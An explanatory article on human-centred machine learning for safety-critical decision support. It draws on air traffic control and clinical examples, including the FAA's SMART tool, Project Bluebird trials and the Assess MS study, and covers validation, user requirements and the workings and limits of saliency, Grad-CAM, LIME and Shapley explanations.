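# Human-centred machine learning in safety-critical decision support: trust, validation and certification

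## Which decisions are at stake, and who has to judge the tool?

Human-centred machine learning is an approach to building, evaluating and deploying models that gives people's goals, work and interests as much attention as technical performance. A model here is a computer program whose behaviour is derived from data. The approach matters most in safety-critical work, where a failure can injure or kill people, or damage property or the environment. Many of the machine-learning tools entering such work offer decision support: they inform or recommend, while a person makes the decision. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Although the person can always reject the tool's advice, people do follow bad advice and ignore good advice, so somebody has to judge the tool before it reaches them and while they use it.

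### How a model comes to give advice

In supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with a known answer, such as an X-ray with the label "fracture". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, sometimes billions of them, to reduce its errors on these examples. The developers (the people who build, train or test the model) then test the finished model on examples held back from training, because a model can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones. Even a perfect score in training does not guarantee correct results on the inputs that arrive after deployment, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

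Air traffic control is the running example here. A controller looks after a block of airspace and must keep the aircraft in it at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Suppose two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet. A hypothetical tool uses their positions, speeds and flight plans, and the wind, to propose a change of heading or height, such as turning the first aircraft 15 degrees right or taking the second down to 34,000 feet. It might be trained on years of recorded traffic and the instructions controllers gave at the time. The controller reads the proposal and either radios it to the pilot or does something else.

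This is somewhat ahead of current practice. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes today's tools as ones that predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts without suggesting how to resolve them. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, a system planned for the Maastricht control centre would propose the best conflict-free solutions and, in some conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a tool named SMART in September 2026 that advises traffic managers on routes and schedules across the whole airspace. The head of the company that builds SMART says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers still keep aircraft apart.

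The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts aviation systems into four levels according to how far they go from advising to acting, which EASA (2026) summarises for other authorities. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person who decides. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The heading tool is at Level 1 as long as the controller has to issue the instruction. If the tool instead transmits its own instruction unless the controller objects within ten seconds, it moves to Level 2 even though the model is unchanged, because the level depends on the working arrangement around the model and cannot be determined from the software alone.

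### Four people, four questions

The controller is a domain expert who need not know any machine learning. He or she has to decide whether to follow this advice now, and may have less than a minute to do so. The tool's success rate last year helps a little, but the two aircraft on the screen may not resemble last year's traffic.

The developer needs to find out what is wrong with the model. After a bad proposal, the developer wants to know whether it belongs to a pattern, such as poor advice whenever one aircraft climbs slowly, and whether the fault lies in the data, the training or the code around the model. Developers have time and can inspect the model, but they may lack the expertise to notice when a proposal keeps the aircraft apart but is one that no competent controller would give.

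An assessor judges whether the evidence justifies putting the system into use. The assessor could be a regulator, or a safety department inside a hospital or an air navigation company. EASA suggests checking whether the tests covered abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones, what the system should not be used for, and whether the role left to the human is realistic.

The person affected, such as a passenger or patient, asks whether they were treated properly, usually after the event and often without knowing that a model was involved. A good outcome does not fully answer this question. A patient may also want to know that somebody competent weighed the advice, and who is accountable for the decision if it was wrong.

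The public dispute over SMART raises these questions together. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system and so cannot comment on its effect on controllers. Some members of Congress claimed that frontline staff heard of the launch only days ahead, or not at all, and so had no time to learn how the tool worked. One of them, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, asked to see the safety testing and to know who is accountable when something goes wrong. After the FAA extended SMART nationwide on 10 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote that they had seen nothing substantive to prove it was "properly validated", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

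These complaints come from political opponents, and tests may have been done but not published. Still, the figures the FAA has released are about savings rather than testing. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports the agency's claim that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those savings might satisfy an airline, but not an assessor, who needs to know how the tool behaves when a data feed fails.

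### What it means to validate a tool

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it meets its users' needs in its intended conditions of use. The National Academies committee describes the difference as whether the system was built correctly and whether it was the right system to build. Suppose the requirements for the heading tool forbid any proposal that would bring two aircraft inside the minimum distances on their predicted paths. Testers can verify that repeatedly in simulation. The tool may pass and still fail validation because its proposals appear too late for a radio call.

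Assurance is the broad process of building justified confidence in a system through evidence and argument. In safety-critical industries, it often produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system satisfies the applicable requirements. Those requirements differ between sectors, and their quality limits how much confidence a certificate can justify.

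Machine learning disrupts the first step of this scheme, verification, which needs a written requirement to check against. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a car looks like. The National Academies committee observes that the training examples serve as the specification for a learned component. If the recorded traffic used to train the heading tool contains no radio failures, the specification omits them, and there is no document where a reviewer would notice the omission. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

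"Validation" causes trouble of its own, since three professions use it for different things. A developer who has validated a model usually means that it scored well on held-out data, examples kept out of training. (Many developers also use "validation set" for the examples with which they choose between versions of a model, and keep a separate test set for the final score.)

To a safety engineer, validation means showing that a tool is fit for its intended use, so the tolerable error depends on that use. Project Bluebird, a British partnership that builds and tests automated air traffic controllers, has a simulator that must reproduce exercises from the training college of NATS, the main British air traffic control company. The simulated aircraft do not fly exactly as the college's do. The team accepted errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, half the separation minimum, because instructors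 thought errors of that size unlikely to change which aircraft come into conflict. The same errors might be far too large for another purpose. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) therefore tie the central claim of their assurance argument for the simulator to "its intended uses", and they acknowledge that they have not yet shown the claim to be true.

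In medicine, validation tests whether a tool still finds the disease among another hospital's patients or on another make of scanner, and whether patients do better when their doctors use it. A model can pass the developer's kind of validation and fail these tests. The two kinds of validation could also be confused in the case of SMART, where a good forecasting score on past traffic would truthfully answer the lawmakers' question about validation without telling them what they wanted to know.

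An experiment by Carvell and colleagues shows how a system can score well and still be unfit for use. They tested two automated controllers, Hawk and Falcon, each on three half-hour simulated exercises from NATS's basic course for trainees. The exercises served as a hidden test set, much as in machine learning, but human instructors marked them and a certified assessor made the final judgement. In the first round, in January 2025, the assessor graded both programs unsatisfactory on safety. After revisions, Hawk was tested again that August and reached a satisfactory grade in planning, coordination and controlling, but it failed again on safety.

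Yet neither program had let two aircraft come too close, so both would have got full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation. The instructors were applying a stricter standard, which trainees learn from the start. A controller should give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. Judging Hawk by that standard, the assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. The result shows that the verdict depends on the standard used, which would be equally true for the heading tool. It is not evidence about learned models, because Hawk uses hand-written rules and Falcon uses mathematical optimisation.

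Human judgement is also imperfect. When at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 half-hour runs, their scores agreed far better than chance (0.64 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but two qualified instructors could still mark the same run differently.

### What an average leaves out

The National Academies committee compares the error rate of image classifiers with the rate commonly expected of safety-critical systems, one in a billion. The best classifier it cites labels 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so its error rate is 30 million times the expected one. The comparison is rough, since most mislabelled photographs would hurt nobody, and engineers often count failures per hour of operation rather than per decision. But a few more percentage points of accuracy would hardly narrow the gap. The committee concludes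 that engineers will have to build systems that stay safe even when the model inside them errs, for instance by adding a different kind of sensor, or by having the model report its own uncertainty so that the system can switch to a fallback. For the heading tool, the fallback might be a simple geometric check on every proposal.

An average score also hides which cases the tool gets wrong. Suppose a test set for the heading tool holds 1,000 conflicts, and in 10 of them an aircraft is swerving around a thunderstorm. A tool that handles the 990 ordinary conflicts correctly and gets the other 10 wrong scores 99 per cent. Training tends to produce this pattern, because a model can lower its overall error by doing better on common cases even if it does worse on rare ones. If a stormy July raises the number of conflicts with swerving aircraft to 100 in every 1,000, the same model scores 90 per cent.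 The National Academies committee reports that this problem occurs frequently in medicine when a model trained on a university hospital's images is used at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

Simulation can supply some of the rare cases if it is unpredictable enough. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, warn that models trained on predictable simulated flights tend to learn those exact paths and then perform poorly on real traffic. Their simulator therefore varies speeds and climb rates, and can delay a pilot's response. Radio failures and intrusions into controlled airspace are among the events an assessor would most like to see, but the paper leaves them to future work.

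Some faults do not lower the average. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was treating background snow as evidence of a bear. Such a pattern, called a shortcut, predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. If the test photographs come from the same collection, they contain the same pattern, so the system can rely on snow and still get an excellent score.

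Safety also depends on how carefully the controller checks the tool's advice. If the heading tool gives bad advice once in every 100 proposals and the controller catches nine bad proposals out of ten, one proposal in 1,000 reaches a pilot as a bad instruction. After two years of mostly sound advice, the controller may check less carefully. If the controller then catches only half of the bad proposals, the rate rises fivefold to one in 200, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. A controller who has come to distrust the tool rejects good proposals and still loses time reading them. EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties that AI brings to aviation, and cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

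Professions disagree about how far safety can depend on a human check. Medical imaging software commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where the usual aim is to show before deployment that a system complies without relying on human intervention. That standard is hard to apply in full to a tool that only advises, because the advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. Tests therefore have to include air traffic controllers in the state in which they normally work. In the United States, the FAA is short of thousands of certified controllers, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime.

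## What does human-centred machine learning ask of a decision-support tool?

Human-centred machine learning began as research into how people without programming skills could train models. Its ideas also apply to tools such as the heading tool, whose users never handle the training data, but someone must first turn those ideas into requirements that an assessor can check.

### From interactive training to a research field

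Fails and Olsen coined the term "interactive machine learning" for a process in which a person adds training examples, tries the model, and adds more until it works well enough. For example, a musician might train a model to play a synthesiser by making arm gestures in front of a sensor and pairing each one with a sound. If a gesture produces the wrong sound, the musician records another example of it. In active learning, by contrast, the algorithm picks the examples for a person to label. Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, describe interactive machine learning as making the computer part of a human design process, instead of putting a human in the loop of an algorithm's process.

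The paper announced a workshop at CHI 2016, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. It aimed to extend this way of thinking to machine learning in general, starting from the claim that human work shapes every model. People gather the data, tune the algorithm and decide what to model, but researchers often leave them out and describe machine learning as algorithms working by themselves on data that happens to exist. For the heading tool, somebody has to choose which years of traffic to use and decide whether an instruction counts as correct merely because a controller once gave it.

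Even the labels can depend on such choices. Fiebrink and Gillies, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, present nine papers that followed the workshop in 2018. For one of them, Dumitrache and colleagues paid online workers to mark relations in medical sentences, such as "fever induces dizziness". The workers often disagreed because the sentences were ambiguous. Dumitrache and colleagues weighted each label by how many workers agreed on it, whereas most researchers would have chosen one correct label for each sentence or discarded the sentence. Their model did about as well as one trained on experts' labels.

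Gillies and colleagues also claim that people and systems adapt to each other. Someone training a gesture recogniser may drop a gesture that the model keeps confusing with another, or buy a different sensor, so the goal changes along the way. Something similar could happen with the heading tool. If controllers come to expect a proposal, they may wait a little longer before dealing with conflicts, and the traffic data recorded for the next round of training will reflect that habit.

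They also claim that accuracy on test data can miss what users value. People who trained gesture controllers also judged a model by how bad its mistakes were and where it drew the boundaries between gestures. Two models with the same accuracy could differ in both respects. The user's purpose can also change which algorithm is best. Kim and Pardo, in another paper from the special issue, built a program to help people mark every occurrence of a sound in a long recording. With active learning, users would have been shown the passages the model was least sure about, because labelling those improves it most. But these users wanted a finished recording rather than a better model, so the program showed them the passages it was most confident about. They finished in half the time it took to mark the recording by hand.

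### Practices and guidelines

A developer can learn from these claims what to pay attention to, but not what to do about it. In *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor (2022) proposes five practices. She is a computer scientist who studies signs of mental illness in social media posts, and several of her examples come from that work.

Chancellor first asks whether machine learning is the right solution at all, and accepts that the answer may be to build nothing. She and her colleagues considered a model that would hide graphic posts from the people who moderate mental health forums. It might spare moderators some distress, but it would not fix unsafe working conditions or poor pay, and the only way to know whether moderators want it is to ask them.

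She also wants developers to recognise that they take a position when they define a problem. When she trains a model to sort people into ill and well, she leaves out relapse and recovery because that makes the problem easier. A team that trains the heading tool to imitate past instructions also assumes that those instructions were good, and should write that assumption down.

The next practice is to consider people other than the user. A face recognition system at an airport affects the traveller and the customs officer, but also people who walk past in the background, people whose photographs were used to train it, and people who refuse to use it. Chancellor also asks computer scientists to treat other fields as equal contributors. For the heading tool, controllers would join the design team from the start instead of trying out a finished product. The controllers' union complained that SMART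 lacked this early involvement.

Finally, developers should anticipate social failures as well as technical ones. A language system that handles African-American Vernacular English poorly has a technical fault, but the fault exists because its developers did not make that dialect a priority. Developers cannot learn this from an error rate, so Chancellor wants them to study their systems in use and find out who suffers when the systems fail and how those people cope.

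Other researchers have written advice for interface designers. According to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, a team at the company found more than 150 recommendations in earlier publications, many of them overlapping. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced these to 18, which 49 design practitioners tested on 20 popular products. The guidelines most relevant to decision support advise designers to make clear what a system can do and how often it may be wrong, and to make its suggestions easy to dismiss or correct. Popular products are an easier test of this advice than safety-critical work, because a bad suggestion does less harm. Someone who dismisses a bad song recommendation loses a second, but an air traffic controller who dismisses a bad heading still has to separate two converging aircraft, with less time to do it.

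Human factors specialists, who study people at work and their tools, tasks and organisations, have dealt with such situations for decades. Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, object that developers usually perfect a medical model in isolation and expect staff and patients to adapt to it. Several of their principles concern how a tool affects its user: whether it helps or harms the user's grasp of the situation, adds to their workload, or leads them to rely on it uncritically. Others cover explanation, teamwork between people and software, training, relations among staff and with patients, and ethics. These effects can build up across many devices. By one estimate, an intensive care worker may be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, and people who hear that many respond late or not at all. A new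 tool that adds another alarm, even an accurate one, could therefore make the ward less safe.

### A tool for multiple sclerosis

Even a team that sets out to design around clinicians can misjudge what they need. Multiple sclerosis, a disease of the central nervous system, can cause tremor, numbness, paralysis and loss of balance, and its course is hard to predict. Neurologists track it by asking patients to perform set movements and scoring each one, often from 0 for no disability to 4 for no function. Two neurologists may score the same patient differently, and so may one neurologist on two occasions, which makes it hard to tell whether the patient has got worse. Assess MS is an experimental system intended to score more consistently. It records each movement with a depth camera and predicts the score using a model trained on clinicians' ratings.

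Morrison, Huckvale and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Ubiquitously Sensed Measures of Motor Ability in Multiple Sclerosis*, looked for a display that would help clinicians use a model's prediction from video. The model analyses boxes cut from the video, each covering part of the picture for part of the recording. It estimates how often the movement inside a box changes direction, then applies a series of branching rules to the results. The developers chose these rules partly because a person can, in theory, follow them step by step.

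The team first showed five clinicians a heat map that the developers had made for their own checks. It combined the most important boxes for all patients and laid them over a picture of one patient. In the finger-to-nose test, the patient stretches out an arm and touches the nose three times. The developers found the map useful because it confirmed that the model was using the area around the nose rather than something irrelevant, such as the patient's height. The clinicians, however, understood little of it even after several explanations. One asked whether the height of a box stood for the size of the tremor. Clinicians watch the patient's body, but many of the boxes lay beside it, where only unsteady patients move. The map also showed the whole recording as a single moment.

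Next, the researchers showed nine neurologists three other kinds of picture. They preferred one that turns a whole video into a single wavy image, with time running from left to right, because they could see the three repetitions and the tremor at a glance. The researchers then drew the model's important boxes onto this image, hoping to show how the model reached a score.

Much of what appeared resulted from programming decisions. The developers had excluded a border of about 100 pixels around the picture, so the model ignored the outstretched hand. They had also made every box last at least a fifth of the video. A movement to the nose and back takes about that long, so no box could isolate the approach to the nose, when this kind of tremor is worst. When the researchers tried a sequence of body images instead, boxes appeared on both sides of a patient who had moved only one arm. Some of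 them just helped the model identify which arm had moved. The model also did not use the third repetition, probably because patients move at different speeds and the recordings were out of step by then.

Boxes at the top of the head were more worrying. Head tremor often accompanies multiple sclerosis, so it may help to predict the score, but it should not count in a test of the arm. If the model relies on it, a patient with a bad arm and a steady head could get too favourable a score. Morrison and colleagues suggest assigning a "curator" trained in both medicine and computing to look for such faults. The curator would need different displays from the clinician's.

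The researchers concluded that showing how the model reaches a score was not enough, because clinicians reach theirs differently. A clinician who learns that a box beside the waist affected the model's score has nothing in their own reasoning to compare it with.

In the third round, the researchers asked 12 clinical collaborators to sketch the screen they would like. Every sketch included the video of the patient. The participants particularly liked the idea of watching videos from two dates side by side, and they wanted any graph of scores over time to show treatment decisions too. Junior doctors wanted a plain number, while senior doctors were more open to seeing the model's uncertainty, and one wanted a reason whenever the system reported no change despite an obvious one.

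The team built an application around these wishes. It shows a patient's scores over time next to relapses and changes of medication, and clicking a score opens the video. A red exclamation mark appears when the software had trouble processing the recording, the training data held few comparable patients, or the model's confidence is low. Another screen places the patient among the people in the training data, so a clinician can see whether a score of 2 is nearly a 3. It also shows whether the patient resembles those with tremor or those who miss the nose, two problems that receive the same score but need different treatment.

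When the 12 collaborators tried the application, none mentioned the exclamation marks until the researchers asked. They liked seeing where a patient fell between two scores, but they concentrated on the videos and paid little attention to the predicted scores, which were the original reason for building the system.

This is weak evidence of clinical benefit, because the participants already worked with the project, the data were simulated from recordings of actors, and nobody measured whether the application improved a decision. The popularity of the videos is also a problem, since clinicians who go back to judging by eye reintroduce the inconsistency that Assess MS was supposed to reduce. The evidence that the heat map failed is stronger, because five clinicians who knew the project well could not use it even with colleagues there to explain it.

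### Whose idea of an explanation?

*The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) argues that many explanations of clinical models reflect what machine learning researchers consider a good explanation and neglect what clinicians want. The group is based mainly at the University of York.

The argument draws on the psychology of expertise. Experts often decide using very few cues. Radiologists used between two and six in one study, and pathologists used between one and four in another. Irrelevant information can make experts' decisions worse. Experts also combine separate facts into larger units, as when a skilled chess player, unlike a beginner, sees a dozen pieces as one familiar position.

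The group's own example is a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient, and doctors have no agreed protocol for the decision. The model uses 25 measurements, and a typical explanation ranks all 25 by importance to the prediction. A doctor is more likely to ask whether oxygenation is adequate and circulation is stable. Jia and colleagues therefore sort the measurements into six groups, such as oxygenation and circulation, and propose adding up the importance within each.

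Human-centred machine learning also requires explanations that arrive in time, come in more than one type, and respond to the user's questions. One type is the counterfactual, a small change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. For one 78-year-old patient, the changes included completing a trial of unaided breathing and receiving 40 per cent oxygen instead of 100. These changes are easy to misread, because turning down the oxygen would change the prediction without making the patient any readier to breathe unaided.

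The complaint fits what happened with the heat map, but the remedy is less certain because Jia and colleagues published it while their experiments with clinicians were still under way. Their six groups are therefore another proposal by researchers about what clinicians need, although one of the six authors works at a hospital. The junior doctors who asked for a plain number might not have wanted anything in those six groups.

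### Does "human-centred" mean anything definite?

If clinicians want different things, a sceptic may suspect that "human-centred" is a term of praise with no fixed meaning, and Chancellor largely concedes the point. People keep asking her whether interviewing users, working with data about humans, or criticising a system without building one counts as human-centred. She finds that existing definitions tie the term to certain values, such as fairness, to certain methods, or to fields such as health. She instead defines it by practices, which should give human and social concerns a focus "equivalent" to that on technical innovation.

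This definition rules out a tool whose developers never thought about anybody's work, but it is harder to apply to ordinary cases. If the developers of the heading tool interviewed ten controllers and then changed only the screen layout, Chancellor would sensibly look at how they conceived, carried out and evaluated the project. But she gives no measure of equivalent focus, so two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same project.

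To try to settle what human-centred AI means, Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions and extracted 78 attributes from them. Fifteen attributes appeared in more than half of the definitions, so the definitions share some vocabulary. Pyae added 11 more with the help of 15 experts, then asked 120 AI professionals and domain experts to rate the resulting 26 from 1 to 7. "Human values" had the highest average rating, 5.91, and "human emotions" had the lowest, 4.82.

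Pyae divides the attributes into four tiers, but the average ratings hardly support this division. Averages in the second tier range only from 5.38 to 5.50, while the standard deviation, which measures how much respondents differed, exceeded one point for every attribute. Most respondents seem to have considered nearly every attribute fairly important. Some attributes, such as "human-centric design", also repeat the term they are meant to clarify. "Human control", on which decision support depends, ranked thirteenth, and respondents disagreed about it more than about any other attribute except "human emotions". Pyae acknowledges that end users were under-represented, which is a serious gap in a study about putting them first.

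The objection therefore holds against the label, since an assessor learns almost nothing when a supplier calls a tool human-centred. It is much weaker against specific requirements, because people who would never agree on a definition can still agree that a controller must be able to reject a proposal in time, and can check whether the tool allows it.

### Six requirements and how to test them

The practices, guidelines and studies support six such demands on a decision-support tool. The tests below use the heading tool as their example, but a hospital could adapt them.

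The tool should meet a real need. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* lists ten principles, including a similar one reached by physicians, hospital staff, policymakers and developers who met in the Netherlands in 2025. Another is that professional groups should take the lead. An assessor can test for need by asking the developers which decision goes wrong now, how often, and how they know. The developers should then try the simplest alternative. The tool fails this test if a fixed geometric rule finds equally good headings, or if the controllers' real problem is too much overtime.

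The tool should also fit the existing work. Sujan and colleagues recommend observing how people actually do a job, which may differ from the official description. Controllers could then use the tool through whole simulated shifts, with normal staffing and interruptions, while observers record how long they spend reading proposals and how many proposals arrive in time for a radio call. Workload should be measured separately in quiet and busy hours, because a tool that saves effort in quiet hours can add to it in busy ones, and an average for the shift would hide this.

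A decision-support tool should show its limits and uncertainty in a way that affects what people do. The exclamation marks that went unnoticed in the multiple sclerosis application show that displaying a warning is not enough. In some exercises, testers could cut off the wind data so that the proposals become less reliable and the tool displays a warning. The warning has failed if controllers accept bad proposals as often with it as without it.

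Users need to be able to reject advice quickly and get the fault corrected. Testers can plant bad proposals in a simulation and time how long controllers take to dismiss them and issue a better instruction. After the tool enters service, an assessor can pick 20 reports of bad advice and trace what happened to each. The assessor should also check what happened to the controller, because Sujan and colleagues warn that clinicians may be less willing to trust and accept a system if they have to prove that an incident was not their fault. A musician can correct a model by adding an example and retraining on the spot, but that remedy is not readily available here because it would change a certified version.

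Evaluation should involve actual users. Jia and colleagues point out that developers often test clinical tools without doctors, assuming that an accurate model will improve doctors' decisions. They want the tools judged by the decisions doctors make with them, and they expect doctor and model together to do better than either alone. For the heading tool, controllers who had no part in its design could handle equivalent traffic with and without it, while instructors mark the resulting flight paths without knowing which were produced with the tool. If the controllers do no better with the tool, its accuracy on past traffic does not justify installing it.

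The last requirement is a plan for failure. Sujan and colleagues note that handing over a patient is difficult and error-prone even between two professionals, and when a tool stops working, the user may have to take over without warning. Testers should therefore make the heading tool fail during a busy exercise, after a pilot has begun a turn it proposed, and see whether the controller can take over and keep the aircraft apart. They should repeat the exercise after a year of routine use, because by then the controllers will have had less practice at finding headings themselves.

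## How are visual explanations made, and do they show what the model does?

A visual explanation is a display meant to show why a model gave an output, or how it behaves in general. The clinicians in the multiple sclerosis project could not read their heat map, but the developers had drawn it from rules they could inspect. Most image models have no such rules, only millions of numbers, so software has to estimate which parts of the image affected the output. This estimate can misdescribe the model even when it is easy to read.

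Many of these displays are feature attributions, which score each input (or feature) by how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over it. The definition of "contributed" differs from method to method.

### Heat maps from gradients

An image model typically computes a score for each possible answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ask how much a score would change if one pixel changed slightly. In a linear model this is easy, because the model multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weight is the answer. A deep neural network passes the image through many layers of such sums, with cut-offs in between, and has no fixed weight for a pixel. But close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves almost like a linear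 model:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for answer $c$, $b$ is a constant, and $w$ holds the gradient, or rate of change, of the score for each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients. The map shows the size of each gradient but not its sign, so brightening a highlighted pixel could either raise or lower the score.

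Gradient saliency answers the question of which pixels would alter the score most if they changed slightly. It cannot tell anyone what would happen if a whole region disappeared. If a model is already certain of a tumour, brightening the suspicious patch may change nothing, and the gradients there will be close to zero even though covering the patch would reverse the result. A later method, integrated gradients, deals with this by starting from a blank image $B$, usually black, fading in the real image $I_0$, and averaging the gradients along the way. The score for pixel $p$ is

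$$\mathrm{IG}_p = (I_{0,p} - B_p)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_p}\right|_{I = B + t(I_0 - B)} dt$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (all blank) to 1 (the real image).

Because of the factor in front, a pixel identical to the blank always scores zero. If the blank is black, black pixels never count, even though a radiologist may be looking for a dark area.

The calculation also works for inputs other than pixels. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a program to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone in a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide. At each step the program could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keep it flying straight. A bar chart showed the gradient for each input, including the aircraft's position and heading and the coordinates of the zone's centre.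 The bars for the zone were tallest while the aircraft was passing it, which the researchers took as a sign that safety dominated the program's decisions then.

The chart supports a weaker conclusion than that. The zone's bars measure only the effect of moving it slightly, but in the simulation the zone always sits in the middle of the square, so the program had no chance to learn that effect. The gradient is also that of the value the program predicts for its best option. If moving the zone closer lowered the predicted value of all three options equally, the bars would be tall even though the zone had no effect on the choice between left and right.

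### Grad-CAM

In medical imaging, heat maps usually come from a method called Grad-CAM. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies described an explanation method, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image and record where each filter responds. The record for one filter is its feature map. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to parts of objects and not just to simple lines. It first works out how strongly the score $y^c$ for an answer depends on each feature map $A^k$:

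$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the map, so $\alpha_k^c$ is an average gradient. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and sets any negative total to zero (the function called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one filter responds to dense patches and has a weight of 0.5 for "tumour", while another responds to ribs and has a weight of −0.2. In a cell where the responses are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.8 and the cell appears bright. In a cell where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the cell stays dark.

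Grad-CAM shows roughly where the evidence for a particular answer lies. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map for "cat" that covers the cat and a map for "dog" that covers the dog, whereas an older method, guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same picture for both. But Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid, often only 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the smooth outline of the highlighted region comes from enlarging the grid. The map also omits evidence against the answer, and it cannot show a radiologist what mattered about the highlighted region, which might be its density, its texture or the tip of a tube.

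### Changing the inputs and recording the outputs

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) divides recent methods into those that use gradients and those that change the inputs and record the outputs. The second kind needs no access to the model's internals, so it would also work on a model that assesses air traffic. Suppose the heading tool contains a risk model that estimates the probability that two aircraft will lose separation, using features such as closing speed and height gap.

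LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one output by fitting a simpler model around it. The software generates many altered versions of the case, for instance with the closing speed 20 knots higher or the height gap 200 feet smaller, and runs the risk model on each. It then looks for a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

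where $f$ is the real model, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered versions $z$ that resemble the original case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights in $g$ become the bars of a chart. For an image, LIME switches whole patches on and off.

LIME therefore finds the simple rule that best approximates the model near this case. The result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If the estimated risk jumps when the height gap falls below 1,000 feet, the height gap gets no bar in a narrow neighbourhood around 1,500 feet, which excludes the jump, but a tall bar in a wider one that includes it. Neither rule necessarily holds for another pair of aircraft.

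Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output with no features known. Suppose the risk model outputs 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.30 with only the closing speed, 0.20 with only the height gap, and 0.70 with both. The closing speed adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.35. The height gap adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

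With more features, the same averaging runs over every order in which they could arrive. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Now take another risk model that is purely additive, so the closing speed always adds 0.35 and the height gap always adds 0.25.

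| | Neither known | Closing speed only | Height gap only | Both known | Bar for closing speed | Bar for height gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Additive model | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The bars are identical, so a reader cannot tell the two models apart from the chart. In the first model, 0.30 of the risk arises only when the two features occur together, and the Shapley calculation splits this equally between them. The difference would matter if the height data feed failed. If the alarm threshold were 0.40, the additive model would still trigger the alarm, with an output of 0.45, but the first model would output 0.30 and would not.

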